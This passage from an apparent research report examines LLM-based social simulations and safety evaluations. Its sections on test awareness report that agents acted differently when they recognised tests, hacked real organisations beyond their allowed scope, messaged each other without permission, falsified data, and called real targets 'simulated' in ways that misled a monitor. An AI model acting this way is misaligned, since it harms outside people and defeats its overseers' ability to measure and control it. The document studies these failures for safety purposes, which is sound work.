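The twins also tended to answer questions correctly even when their human counterparts did not. A government that used such twins to test a rule requiring shops to display their fees might wrongly conclude that customers already knew the fees. Giving the models more information about each person does not seem to solve this. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, it reduced seven of eight measured distortions by about half but left excessive rationality in the economic games unchanged.

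A model sometimes imitates a human error because its training data describes that error. People tend to keep an option that someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because they were reproducing the published result. A simulation that reproduces famous experiments may therefore fail on a new policy, which has no published result.

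### Is convincing role-play enough?

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that researchers often mistake a convincing performance for a valid simulation. Many ways of making decisions can produce the same plausible text. For example, one taxpayer might declare all her income because she is honest and another because she fears an audit, yet both could say, "I always declare everything." The difference appears only when the government cuts audits. A model that has learned to sound like a taxpayer may then react like either of them or like neither.

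They also argue that a society consists of more than people talking to each other. Institutions and platforms determine what people see, what they can do and what they must give up to do it. The same users may become more or less polarised depending on which posts a platform recommends. A simulation that consists only of agents sending each other messages has no recommendation system, so it can't show the effect of changing one. Researchers may then attribute an outcome to the agents' personalities when it was caused by the order in which the agents spoke or the information they started with.

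This is a strong objection to using transcripts as evidence. It is weaker when a simulation has correctly predicted the effects of real interventions, but none of the studies above showed this for people who influence one another over time.

Anthis and other supporters of the method are more optimistic. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* reports their view that fairly crude techniques have already produced promising results, and describes the tests by Hewitt and colleagues. Anthis thinks another year of work could substantially improve the method if other researchers join in, and argues that social scientists need tools that keep up with rapid changes in technology and society.

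Some evidence suggests that the models can improve. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The best model's predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. But the climate experiment shows why researchers would have to check separately whether the model had also become better at predicting effects.

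Supporters and critics could agree on many uses of simulated people. A researcher can use them to find confusing questions before running a survey, or to choose five promising messages out of 100 for a trial with real people. A bad choice at this stage wastes some effort, but the trial will usually reveal it, so the objections matter most when the simulation replaces the trial.

### PolicySim

PolicySim, the system for testing a platform's policies on simulated users, partly addresses both objections. Its simulation includes the recommendation system, and Huang and colleagues trained the simulated users on real users' behaviour instead of relying on instructions alone.

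They first build a profile of each user from their posts and account data, including their likely occupation, interests and writing style. A small language model then sees a profile and a topic and learns to reproduce what that user actually did, such as reposting a message or writing a reply. In a further stage of training, it compares the user's real response with responses that an untrained model invented. This stage increases the ratio

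[*P*(real) / *P*₀(real)] / [*P*(invented) / *P*₀(invented)],

where *P* is the probability the model now gives to a response and *P*₀ the probability it gave before this stage. If the real response becomes one and a half times as likely and the invented one half as likely, the ratio is 3.

On Twitter data, the trained stand-ins chose the same kind of action as the real user 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same model without the training and 36.1% for random choice. Training also made the text of their posts somewhat more similar to real posts. But a language model rated how convincingly the stand-ins imitated human activity at 59 out of 100, compared with 72 for an untrained Llama model.

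These checks are mostly on individuals. Huang and colleagues simulated a population's reactions to 2022 news about American abortion law. In the simulation, average support for anti-abortion legislation fell quickly and then gradually rose. They say this matches the expected course of public opinion, but their main results do not compare the simulated trend with measured opinion. The users' data came from 2020, almost two years before the events.

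PolicySim then searches for a better recommendation policy. When the goal is to bring together people who disagree, it scores each recommendation by roughly

reward = (difference in views / 2) × engagement × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity).

Views range from −1 to 1, so two users at opposite extremes get the full score for disagreement. If the reply has a toxicity of 0.1, the last factor is 0.6. In the simulation, the resulting policy raised the share of interactions between people with opposing views from 4% to 56% and lowered average toxicity from 0.056 to 0.039. A separate policy cut the spread of misinformation from 40% to 24%, compared with 26% for a simpler method.

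All of these gains occurred among simulated users. If they are more polite than real users, the system may learn to pair people who would insult each other. A real reply with a toxicity of 0.25 would reduce the reward to zero. The search makes this problem worse because it favours any policy that works on the simulated users, including those that work only because these users are unrealistic.

The published validation therefore gives some evidence that the stand-ins behave like real individuals, but little evidence that they can predict the effects of a policy or how opinions develop as users interact. A platform could test such predictions by simulating a past change to its recommendations and comparing the results with what its users did. It would have to train the stand-ins only on data from before the change.

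### MatrAIx and the 91.5% figure

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents 8.3 billion profiles of simulated people, about as many as there are people on Earth. Each profile can specify up to 1,290 traits, from age and language to attitude to risk. A language model takes on a profile and answers a survey, talks to a chatbot or uses a website or app. A company might use the system to find out which customers would still buy a pack of soft drinks after a price rise.

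The researchers report that the project's agents followed their assigned traits in 91.5% of trials. They chose ten traits and tested each in the four settings, with five profiles that had the trait and five that had its opposite, for a total of 400 trials. A language model read the record of each trial and judged that the agent had behaved as its profile required in 366 of them.

This comparison included no human behaviour, so the figure measures how closely the agents follow their descriptions. Suppose that 60% of people who describe themselves as cautious turn down a risky offer, as do 30% of those who describe themselves as bold. If agents followed their descriptions perfectly, all of the cautious ones and none of the bold ones would decline, and the simulation would score 100%. A simulation that matched people exactly would score only 65%, because 40% of its cautious agents would accept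 the offer and 30% of its bold ones would decline. Beyond a certain point, then, a higher score can mean that the agents are more stereotyped.

In the project's other main check, six people gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 to profiles that a model had extracted from sources such as biographies and product reviews. The ratings support the claim that the profiles reflect their sources, but they are similarly limited, because an agent with an accurate profile may still act differently from the person it simulates.

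In one task, agents run by three models ranked four groups of simulated users, each with a different level of trust, in the same order. Such agreement makes it less likely that a finding is a quirk of one model. It is weaker evidence about how real people behave, because the models may share stereotypes.

Li and colleagues recommend the system for screening products, but say that human studies are still needed before anyone applies its conclusions to real populations. A developer could reasonably use it to discover that many agents fail to find a privacy setting, then check whether the menu is confusing. To predict how many customers a price rise would drive away, the developer would need data on what real customers buy.

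## What if an agent recognises the test, or the test is not sealed off?

An AI agent that recognises a test may look safer or more dangerous than it is. Researchers can make the test more lifelike, for example by giving the agent live internet access, but then its actions can reach real people. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that agents under test had acted on real systems outside the test.

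### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose an agent recognises half of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 4% of the rest. Its measured misbehaviour rate is then 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 4% = 2%. In deployment, the rate may be 4%, so a developer who relied on the tests to decide on a release could underestimate the risk by half.

More generally, let *r* be the share of tests the agent recognises and *f* the share of real tasks it mistakes for tests. Let *a* be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and *b* its rate when it does not. Then

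test rate = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

deployment rate = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*.

The example assumes that *f* is zero. If the agent mistook one in ten real tasks for a test and behaved well in those too, its deployment rate would be 3.6%. The example also assumes that *b* is the same in tests and in deployment. Researchers often fill their tests with temptations, so an agent that misbehaves in 4% of the tests it fails to recognise may misbehave much less often in ordinary work. Finally, the example assumes that recognising a test causes the good behaviour. If the agent would have behaved well anyway in the tests it recognises, recognition hides no misbehaviour, and 2% is the right figure for that mix of tasks.

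Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse in it than in deployment. An agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in an attack. If it recognises half the tests, and misbehaves in 10% of those and 4% of the others, the measured rate is 7%. For such an agent, *f* matters a great deal, because the agent is more dangerous whenever it mistakes the real world for a simulation.

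### Measuring test awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and count how often it mentions being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats this count as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that do not reason in writing mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

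Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* does this, as did an earlier benchmark with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best models in that earlier benchmark scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

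Researchers can also examine a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these signals in six models, and in every one it separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7. This shows that the models carry information about the difference, but that information may not affect their behaviour.

The methods can give opposite results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone reading only the models' reasoning would have concluded that test awareness had almost disappeared.

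The method used to measure test recognition affects how far researchers should adjust a result. Suppose a test finds misbehaviour in 2% of runs and, in the worst case, the agent always behaves well when it recognises the test. If it recognises the test in 2.3% of runs, it misbehaves in 2/0.977, or about 2.05%, of the others. If it recognises the test in 45.5% of runs, the rate is 2/0.545, or about 3.7%. The right rate may lie between these, because asking a model whether it was in a test can make it suspicious.

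There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who added reasoning about being tested to models' chains of thought, or removed it, and found that the rate of covert actions changed. Another study found that models which mention tests more often also tend to behave more safely, but that correlation could have other causes.

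Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's results for the company's newest model, which mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different models and tests, so they do not form a single trend.

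Astra also behaved well in Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

On this one task, test recognition seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between Astra's and Sol's rates of misbehaviour. If recognition had hidden half of Astra's misbehaviour, the true rate would still be only 0.34%. To hide a rate as high as Sol's, Astra would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the runs and behave perfectly in all of them. That is possible, since models don't always write down what they notice, but it assumes much more than the recorded recognition rate of 50.6% supports.

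### Tests rebuilt from real work

Building tests from records of real use can make them harder to recognise. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models in Codex, its coding agent. For each task, the researchers removed the last turn of the conversation and had Astra write a new one. When Astra used a tool, another language model made up the tool's response, sometimes after running code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace. A monitoring model then graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

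To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original record and the simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol in the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work.

OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative because several different models had done the original work. But an agent inside the simulation can probe it and may notice things that the judge, which compared two finished records, would miss. The 0.76% is also useful as a rough estimate of *f*, and suggests that agents do occasionally mistake real work for a test.

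Astra's 9.6% is far below the 41% to 51% that Apollo found in its specially designed tests. Using real tasks therefore probably makes a simulation harder to recognise, although the two groups may have counted awareness differently. However, ordinary work puts little pressure on the agent. Only 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) received a grade of 3 or more, for actions such as using a credential without permission, compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. When the researchers left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags than Sol, so openly stated awareness does not explain its better record.

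Neither model received a grade of 4, which the researchers reserve for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about

3/*n*

at 95% confidence. Here that is one task in 18,000, or about 55 in every million. Even this limit assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that the simulated tasks are typical. The simulation also replaced only the final turn of each conversation, so a plan that took many turns to develop had little chance to appear.

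### The same institute, with and without the internet

A simulator that generates every response will sometimes get one wrong, and a capable agent may notice. A live connection avoids this problem but removes the barrier between the test and people outside it. The residents of *Emergence World* also had a live connection.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers its tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer,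 who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35 went out of bounds. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. A live connection can therefore let one run contaminate the next, which makes the failure rate harder to interpret.

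The evaluators deliberately gave the agents internet access, so no agent broke out of the test environment. The agents did exceed a limit on how they could use that access, but the evaluators had left this limit largely unstated. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify what they could do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, since it also occurred when agents had everything they needed.

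AISI then designed a test of similar behaviour with no live connection. Its results for Astra appear in OpenAI's system card, and AISI published its own account on 28 September 2026. Astra received a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to its actions. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

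Because nobody outside could be hurt, AISI could run the test almost a thousand times, changing only one instruction. Repeating the July test on the live internet would have put more people at risk. The thirtyfold drop makes it more plausible that the missing instruction contributed to the July incident, though that incident involved different models.

In the simulated test, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. OpenAI notes that if Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The 12% would then mostly reflect *a*, its misbehaviour in recognised tests, and leave *b* unknown. AISI is running further experiments to find out.

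### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had got out of an internal test of their hacking ability and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to the test's problems. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and communicated with one another without permission.

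The difficulty of the tasks seems to have contributed to the incident. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. Researchers who set an impossible task may apply an extreme load without meaning to. Here, it made the agents search further and further from the problem they had been given.

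OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first review. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

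| Test | Boundary that failed | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Isolation from the internet, which the agents broke | Parts of OpenAI's research systems, Hugging Face's production systems and some accounts on other services |
| Anthropic's tests, built by the company Irregular | Isolation from the internet, missing because of a configuration error | One company's user data, a security company's database and other outside systems |
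| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | Isolation from the internet, missing because of a configuration error | A real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target |
| AISI's test in July | A limit on the use of deliberate internet access, which the instructions did not state | A public software project, its maintainers and other online services |

Most of these failures went unnoticed for some time. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves. At OpenAI, one team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know what these signs meant. General security monitoring alerted AISI three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped the test within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, tighter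 network controls, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

Outside scrutiny has been partial so far. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, the agents had been communicating without permission since May and had gained control of an internal research cluster by 19 July. METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents and has access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

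### What did the agents take to be real?

An agent can know it is in a test and still recognise that the company it is attacking is real. It may also think, rightly or wrongly, that the test allows the attack. The agents in these incidents held different combinations of these beliefs.

OpenAI's agents tried to work out how the grader would score them, so they plainly knew that they were in a test. Some had found the right answer days earlier but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the grader to demand more. At least some also recognised Hugging Face as a real third party. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but gave finding the solution as a reason to continue. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused until a fellow agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI chose these excerpts, so they do not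 show how many agents reasoned this way.

Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This model was mostly mistaken about what it had permission to do, and a clearer statement of the limits might have prevented the mistake.

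An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it was using was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Later the model realised its mistake and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that newer models respond better. But when researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the real run may have ended well by luck.

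Mythos 5 is the hardest case to interpret. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but has since withdrawn that explanation, saying it relied too much on the model's statements. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

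Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Measurements of its internal activity are only weak evidence that it was less certain than it claimed. AISI says the evidence about what Mythos 5 took to be real in AISI's test is mixed, and that it can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

If a model can persuade itself that a real target is simulated, researchers cannot measure its test awareness just by counting how often it says it is in a simulation. Some of those statements are false and serve as excuses, and they can also mislead an automated grader. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried on the transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

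Anthropic has since rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. They may be harmless in the real world, or they may make the same excuse there. Researchers can test this safely by varying how real the simulated target looks. A model that attacks only obvious fakes should stop as evidence grows that the target is real, whereas one that is making excuses will continue for longer, as Mythos 5 did.

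## What can a simulated test establish, and what can it not?

AISI's simulated test of Astra is convincing evidence that the model can attack systems outside its task. It is much weaker evidence of how often Astra would do so in ordinary work, because AISI deliberately set a very difficult challenge. The test also does not show that explicit instructions make the model safe, even though only 2 of 500 runs went wrong when the instructions were more explicit. Researchers therefore need to decide what they are claiming before they can judge how well a test supports it.

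### Five claims, in order of strength

The table lists five claims researchers might make after a simulated test, ordered from the least evidence usually needed to the most. The examples are about fines for AI sellers that collude.

| Claim | What must be true of the simulation | Fitting use | Overreaching use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | Every step that leads to the failure is also possible in reality | Closing a loophole that one simulated seller found | Announcing that most sellers will use the loophole |
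| A mechanism explains the failure | Removing the mechanism alone prevents the failure, and the mechanism also exists in reality | Showing that public price data can help sellers divide a market | Concluding that public price data caused a particular real cartel |
| One option does better than another | Any error that favours one option is smaller than the gap between them | Choosing two of ten schedules of fines for a trial | Declaring the winner best for every market |
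| A failure occurs at a given rate | Participants behave as they really would, and each kind of situation is as common as in reality | Estimating collusion in a market whose records match the simulation | Planning enforcement around a rate from a market designed to tempt sellers |
| The real system is safe | The simulation covers every serious failure and stays accurate as people adapt | Supporting a safety case alongside trials and monitoring | Skipping the trial because no simulated seller colluded |

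A single run can establish that a failure is possible. One miscalculated bid was enough to show that the FCC's auction software contained an error. But the bribes that simulated transport officers took from made-up fuel syndicates are poor evidence of a weakness in government.

Reproducing a failure in a simulation isn't enough to explain why it happened. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Simulated households move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and even mild preferences can separate the groups almost completely. The model shows that a city could become segregated without anybody wanting it, but not that a particular city became segregated this way, because discrimination by landlords could produce the same pattern.

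A failure rate depends on how often each kind of situation comes up. Suppose an agent fails in 20% of difficult tasks and 0.1% of routine ones, and the simulation reproduces both figures exactly. If half of the simulated tasks are difficult, the agent fails in about 10% of them. If only one real task in a hundred is difficult, its real failure rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%.

The simulation would overstate the rate more than thirtyfold, even though it got every task right. Researchers can correct the overstatement if they know the real mix of tasks, but stress tests usually leave that mix out on purpose.

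Calling a system safe means claiming that it will avoid every serious failure, including those nobody thought to simulate. The bank Dexia, for example, passed a test of its capital and then ran into trouble because it could not keep borrowing.

Researchers do not have to establish the five claims in order. For example, an insurer can predict the rate of car accidents from past records without explaining any of the accidents.

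### What a clean record shows

People easily mistake a test without failures for proof of safety. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons about this mistake when some were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

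(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large *n*, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit on severe misbehaviour in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks came from this calculation.

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. That result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. Researchers would need about three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses.

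After a single clean run, the equation becomes 1 − *p* = 0.05, so the failure rate could be as high as 95%. *Emergence World* reports only one run of its all-Claude town, which had no crime. That run alone is compatible with crime in 95% of such towns.

The shortcut doesn't work for one clean run, since 3/1 would mean a failure rate of 300%. Eypasch and colleagues give it for more than 30 cases. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large *n* and point out that the exact bound is not hard to calculate. For ten clean runs, the exact bound is 26% and the shortcut gives 30%.

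These bounds describe a bad case, so comparing them with ordinary estimates can mislead, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose one safety procedure never fails in 50 runs and another fails once in 50. The first has an upper bound of 6% and the second an observed rate of 2%, so a manager who compared those two numbers would choose the second, even though it failed more often.

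The paper also warns that combining such bounds compounds the pessimism. If a system has two components and each passes 300 separate tests, adding their bounds gives a combined failure rate of up to 2%. But if the combined rate were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance of both passing every test, so the correct bound is 1%.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If researchers run 30 scenarios ten times each and the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have 30 observations, not 300. The bound is then about 10%.

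### When a comparison survives the simulation's errors

A simulation can get both failure rates wrong and still identify the better option. Suppose option A fails in 4% of simulated runs and option B in 8%. Let *e*ᴬ and *e*ᴮ be the number of percentage points by which the real rates exceed the simulated ones. The real gap between B and A is then

(8 + *e*ᴮ) − (4 + *e*ᴬ) = 4 + *e*ᴮ − *e*ᴬ.

If a simulation gives failure rates of 4% under option A and 8% under option B, A is better in reality unless the simulation underestimates A's rate by over 4 points more than it underestimates B's. If it misses 10 points of failures under both options, the real rates are 14% and 18%, and A is still better. If it misses 6 points under A and only 1 under B, the real rates are 10% and 9%, and B is better.

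Researchers should therefore look for errors that affect one option more than the other. The collusion experiment probably has such an error, because only the fines gave sellers a reason to learn how to evade its measures of collusion. But severe collusion was 38.8 points less common with fines than with the written ban. The ban would be more effective only if counting hidden collusion raised the figure for fines by over 38.8 points more than it raised the figure for the ban.

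A difference between two options can also be due to chance. With 100 runs of each option, the 95% margin of error on the gap between a 4% rate and an 8% rate is about 6.6 points either way, so the two options might be equal even within the simulation. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin is about 2.1 points.

More runs reduce only this kind of error. If *b* is the difference between the simulation's long-run failure rate, *p*, and the real one, the typical error of an estimate from *n* runs is

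√(*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose the real rate is 10% and the simulation's long-run rate is 4%. The typical error is 6.3 percentage points with 100 runs and 6.0 with 10,000, so doing a hundred times as many runs barely improves accuracy. But the margin of error around 4% shrinks to 0.4 points, which makes the wrong estimate look far more certain.

### The weakest link

Singh and colleagues have a method for deciding how strong a claim a test can support. They treat fidelity as relative to the claim, so a simulator with lifelike scenery may still be useless for studying how a robot's hand grips a cup. They list 15 properties of a test environment, including fidelity, the realism of its timing, containment and evidence that its results transfer to real use. For a given claim, researchers grade each property as strong, moderate, weak or absent. If they can't tell how strong a property is,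 they grade it as absent.

They then pick out the necessary properties, those whose failure would be enough to invalidate the claim. The support for the claim is the lowest grade among them:

support = min(grades of the necessary properties).

Improving any other property makes no difference.

In one case study, Singh and colleagues consider the claim that software that detects most of the recorded attacks on one water-treatment plant will protect other water plants. Researchers built this small but real plant for security experiments. It has six stages, with working sensors and industrial controllers, and researchers have recorded what happens when they attack it.

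| Property of the test plant | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the tests, observation, containment, realistic network, attacks with physical effects, real controllers | Strong | Researchers can safely attack working equipment and record the effects |
| Fidelity and realism of the equipment | Moderate | The equipment is real, but it represents only one plant |
| Coverage of possible attacks | Weak | The recordings contain a fixed set of attacks |
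| Evidence of transfer to other plants | Weak | Nobody has established that the results hold elsewhere |

The claim needs both coverage and transfer, so its support is weak despite six strong grades. The test does support the narrower claim that the software works on this plant against these attacks. More realistic pumps would not strengthen the wider claim. Researchers would have to test the software on other plants and against new attacks, and doing only one would leave the grade at weak.

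The result depends on which properties count as necessary. Singh and colleagues want researchers to take these from technical standards where they exist, and otherwise from an analysis of likely threats, which they accept leaves more room for dispute. They also graded the case studies themselves, without an independent panel. Their list of 15 properties may need additions, because it omits coverage, which they include among the assumptions behind a claim.

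Rating a claim by its weakest evidence is conservative in that it ignores ways in which one kind of evidence might make up for a lack of another. The designers of an earlier credibility scale for simulations considered combining scores this way but chose to report them separately. But the rule can also be too generous. If a claim depends on three independent conditions and each is 80% likely to hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%. The weakest condition therefore sets only an upper limit on how well the claim is supported.

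Under this rule, the collusion experiment can support a claim about how these models behave in this simulated market. A claim that the fines would work in a real market also needs evidence that the simulated results transfer to real markets. There is none, so the claim as a whole is unsupported. Most simulations of a new social rule would get the same grade, because nobody can compare their results with the effects of a rule that no one has used. This grade is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between two untried rules.

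### Is simulation for exploring, not predicting?

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* offers one response, arguing that the "value [of simulations] lies not in prediction, but in revealing unintended consequences". Some of the argument's three premises are stronger than others.

The paper starts from the premise that people and firms adapt to rules. Its hypothetical example is a regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk hiring software. Companies respond by splitting the software into parts that each fall below the audit threshold. The combined software still discriminates, but no auditor examines it as a whole. The paper states that this pattern has occurred repeatedly but documents no case. The general premise is still sound, since traders adapted to Nasdaq's smaller tick.

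The next premise is that regulators cannot count on a rule having largely predictable effects, because people adapt. This is reasonable for exact figures over many years, but too pessimistic as a claim about all predictions. Researchers may be able to predict the direction of an effect, or which of two rules will do better, without knowing how large the effects will be. The hiring example is itself a prediction about how companies would respond to a threshold.

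The third premise, that a simplified simulation can still reveal unintended consequences, holds if the simulated actors can do what real ones would. A simulated company can split its software only if the researchers have made that action possible. Language models that write freely are less restricted, but Wu and colleagues warn that a pattern in such a simulation may be an artefact of the model rather than evidence about society. Researchers should therefore treat a surprising result as something to investigate.

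Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because regulators have to choose a policy, and they can't do that without some prediction of what it will do. Suppose a simulation suggests that fines for collusion could drive small sellers out of a market. The regulator can prevent this with an exemption that costs €2 million, and the loss of the sellers would cost €50 million. The exemption is worthwhile if the chance of losing them is greater than

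2/50 = 4%.

The regulator needs some reason to think that the chance is above or below 4%, but it doesn't need to know the exact chance. A simulated run in which the sellers leave shows only that they could leave.

Defenders of exploration could reply that regulators should choose policies that work acceptably in many scenarios or are easy to reverse. This is often good advice, and it removes the need to say which scenario is most likely. But regulators still have to predict how each policy would perform in each scenario.

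Researchers who build agent-based models have had a similar argument. According to Thompson and Derr (*Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, 2009), the modeller Joshua Epstein claimed that the ability to predict should play only a minor part in judging an explanation. They replied that this contradicted centuries of scientific practice, and thought the claim came from a mistaken fear that agent-based models needed defending against the complaint that they don't necessarily forecast events.

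Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, answered that settling the dispute requires first defining "prediction." A forecast states what will happen, whereas a policy choice depends on what would happen under each option. Lucas's criticism of economic models rested on this difference.

Exploration is therefore enough to support the first claim in the table, that a failure can happen. Anyone who uses the result to choose between rules is making the third claim, that one option does better, and needs evidence for it.

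### Why more detail can make a simulation less reliable

Each detail that makes a simulation more lifelike also adds settings that researchers have to measure or guess. Wu and colleagues argue that trying to copy society exactly adds parameters and artificial assumptions, which can make a model fit past data too closely and become harder to check.

Suppose a simple traffic model is typically wrong by 5 percentage points because of what it leaves out and by 2 points because its settings are uncertain. If the two errors are independent, the total error is typically √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 points. A more detailed model leaves out less, which reduces the first error to 2 points, but its many uncertain settings raise the second to 7. Its total error is typically √(2² + 7²), or 7.3 points.

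Detail also makes it harder to find out which assumptions matter. If a model has five uncertain settings with three plausible values each, researchers can run all 243 combinations. With 20 such settings, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them, so they may never discover that their conclusion depends on a wrong guess about one setting.

Leaving too much out of a model can also do harm. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, cite the collapse of the North Atlantic cod fisheries as a case where scientific modelling made things worse. They note that some people have blamed such failures on models that were too simple for what they represented.

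A detail is worth adding if the claim depends on it and researchers have data to set it. In a model of a congestion charge, for example, the results depend heavily on whether commuters can travel earlier, and researchers can find this out by asking them. If an important detail can't be measured, researchers can vary it across its plausible range and check whether the same option remains better.

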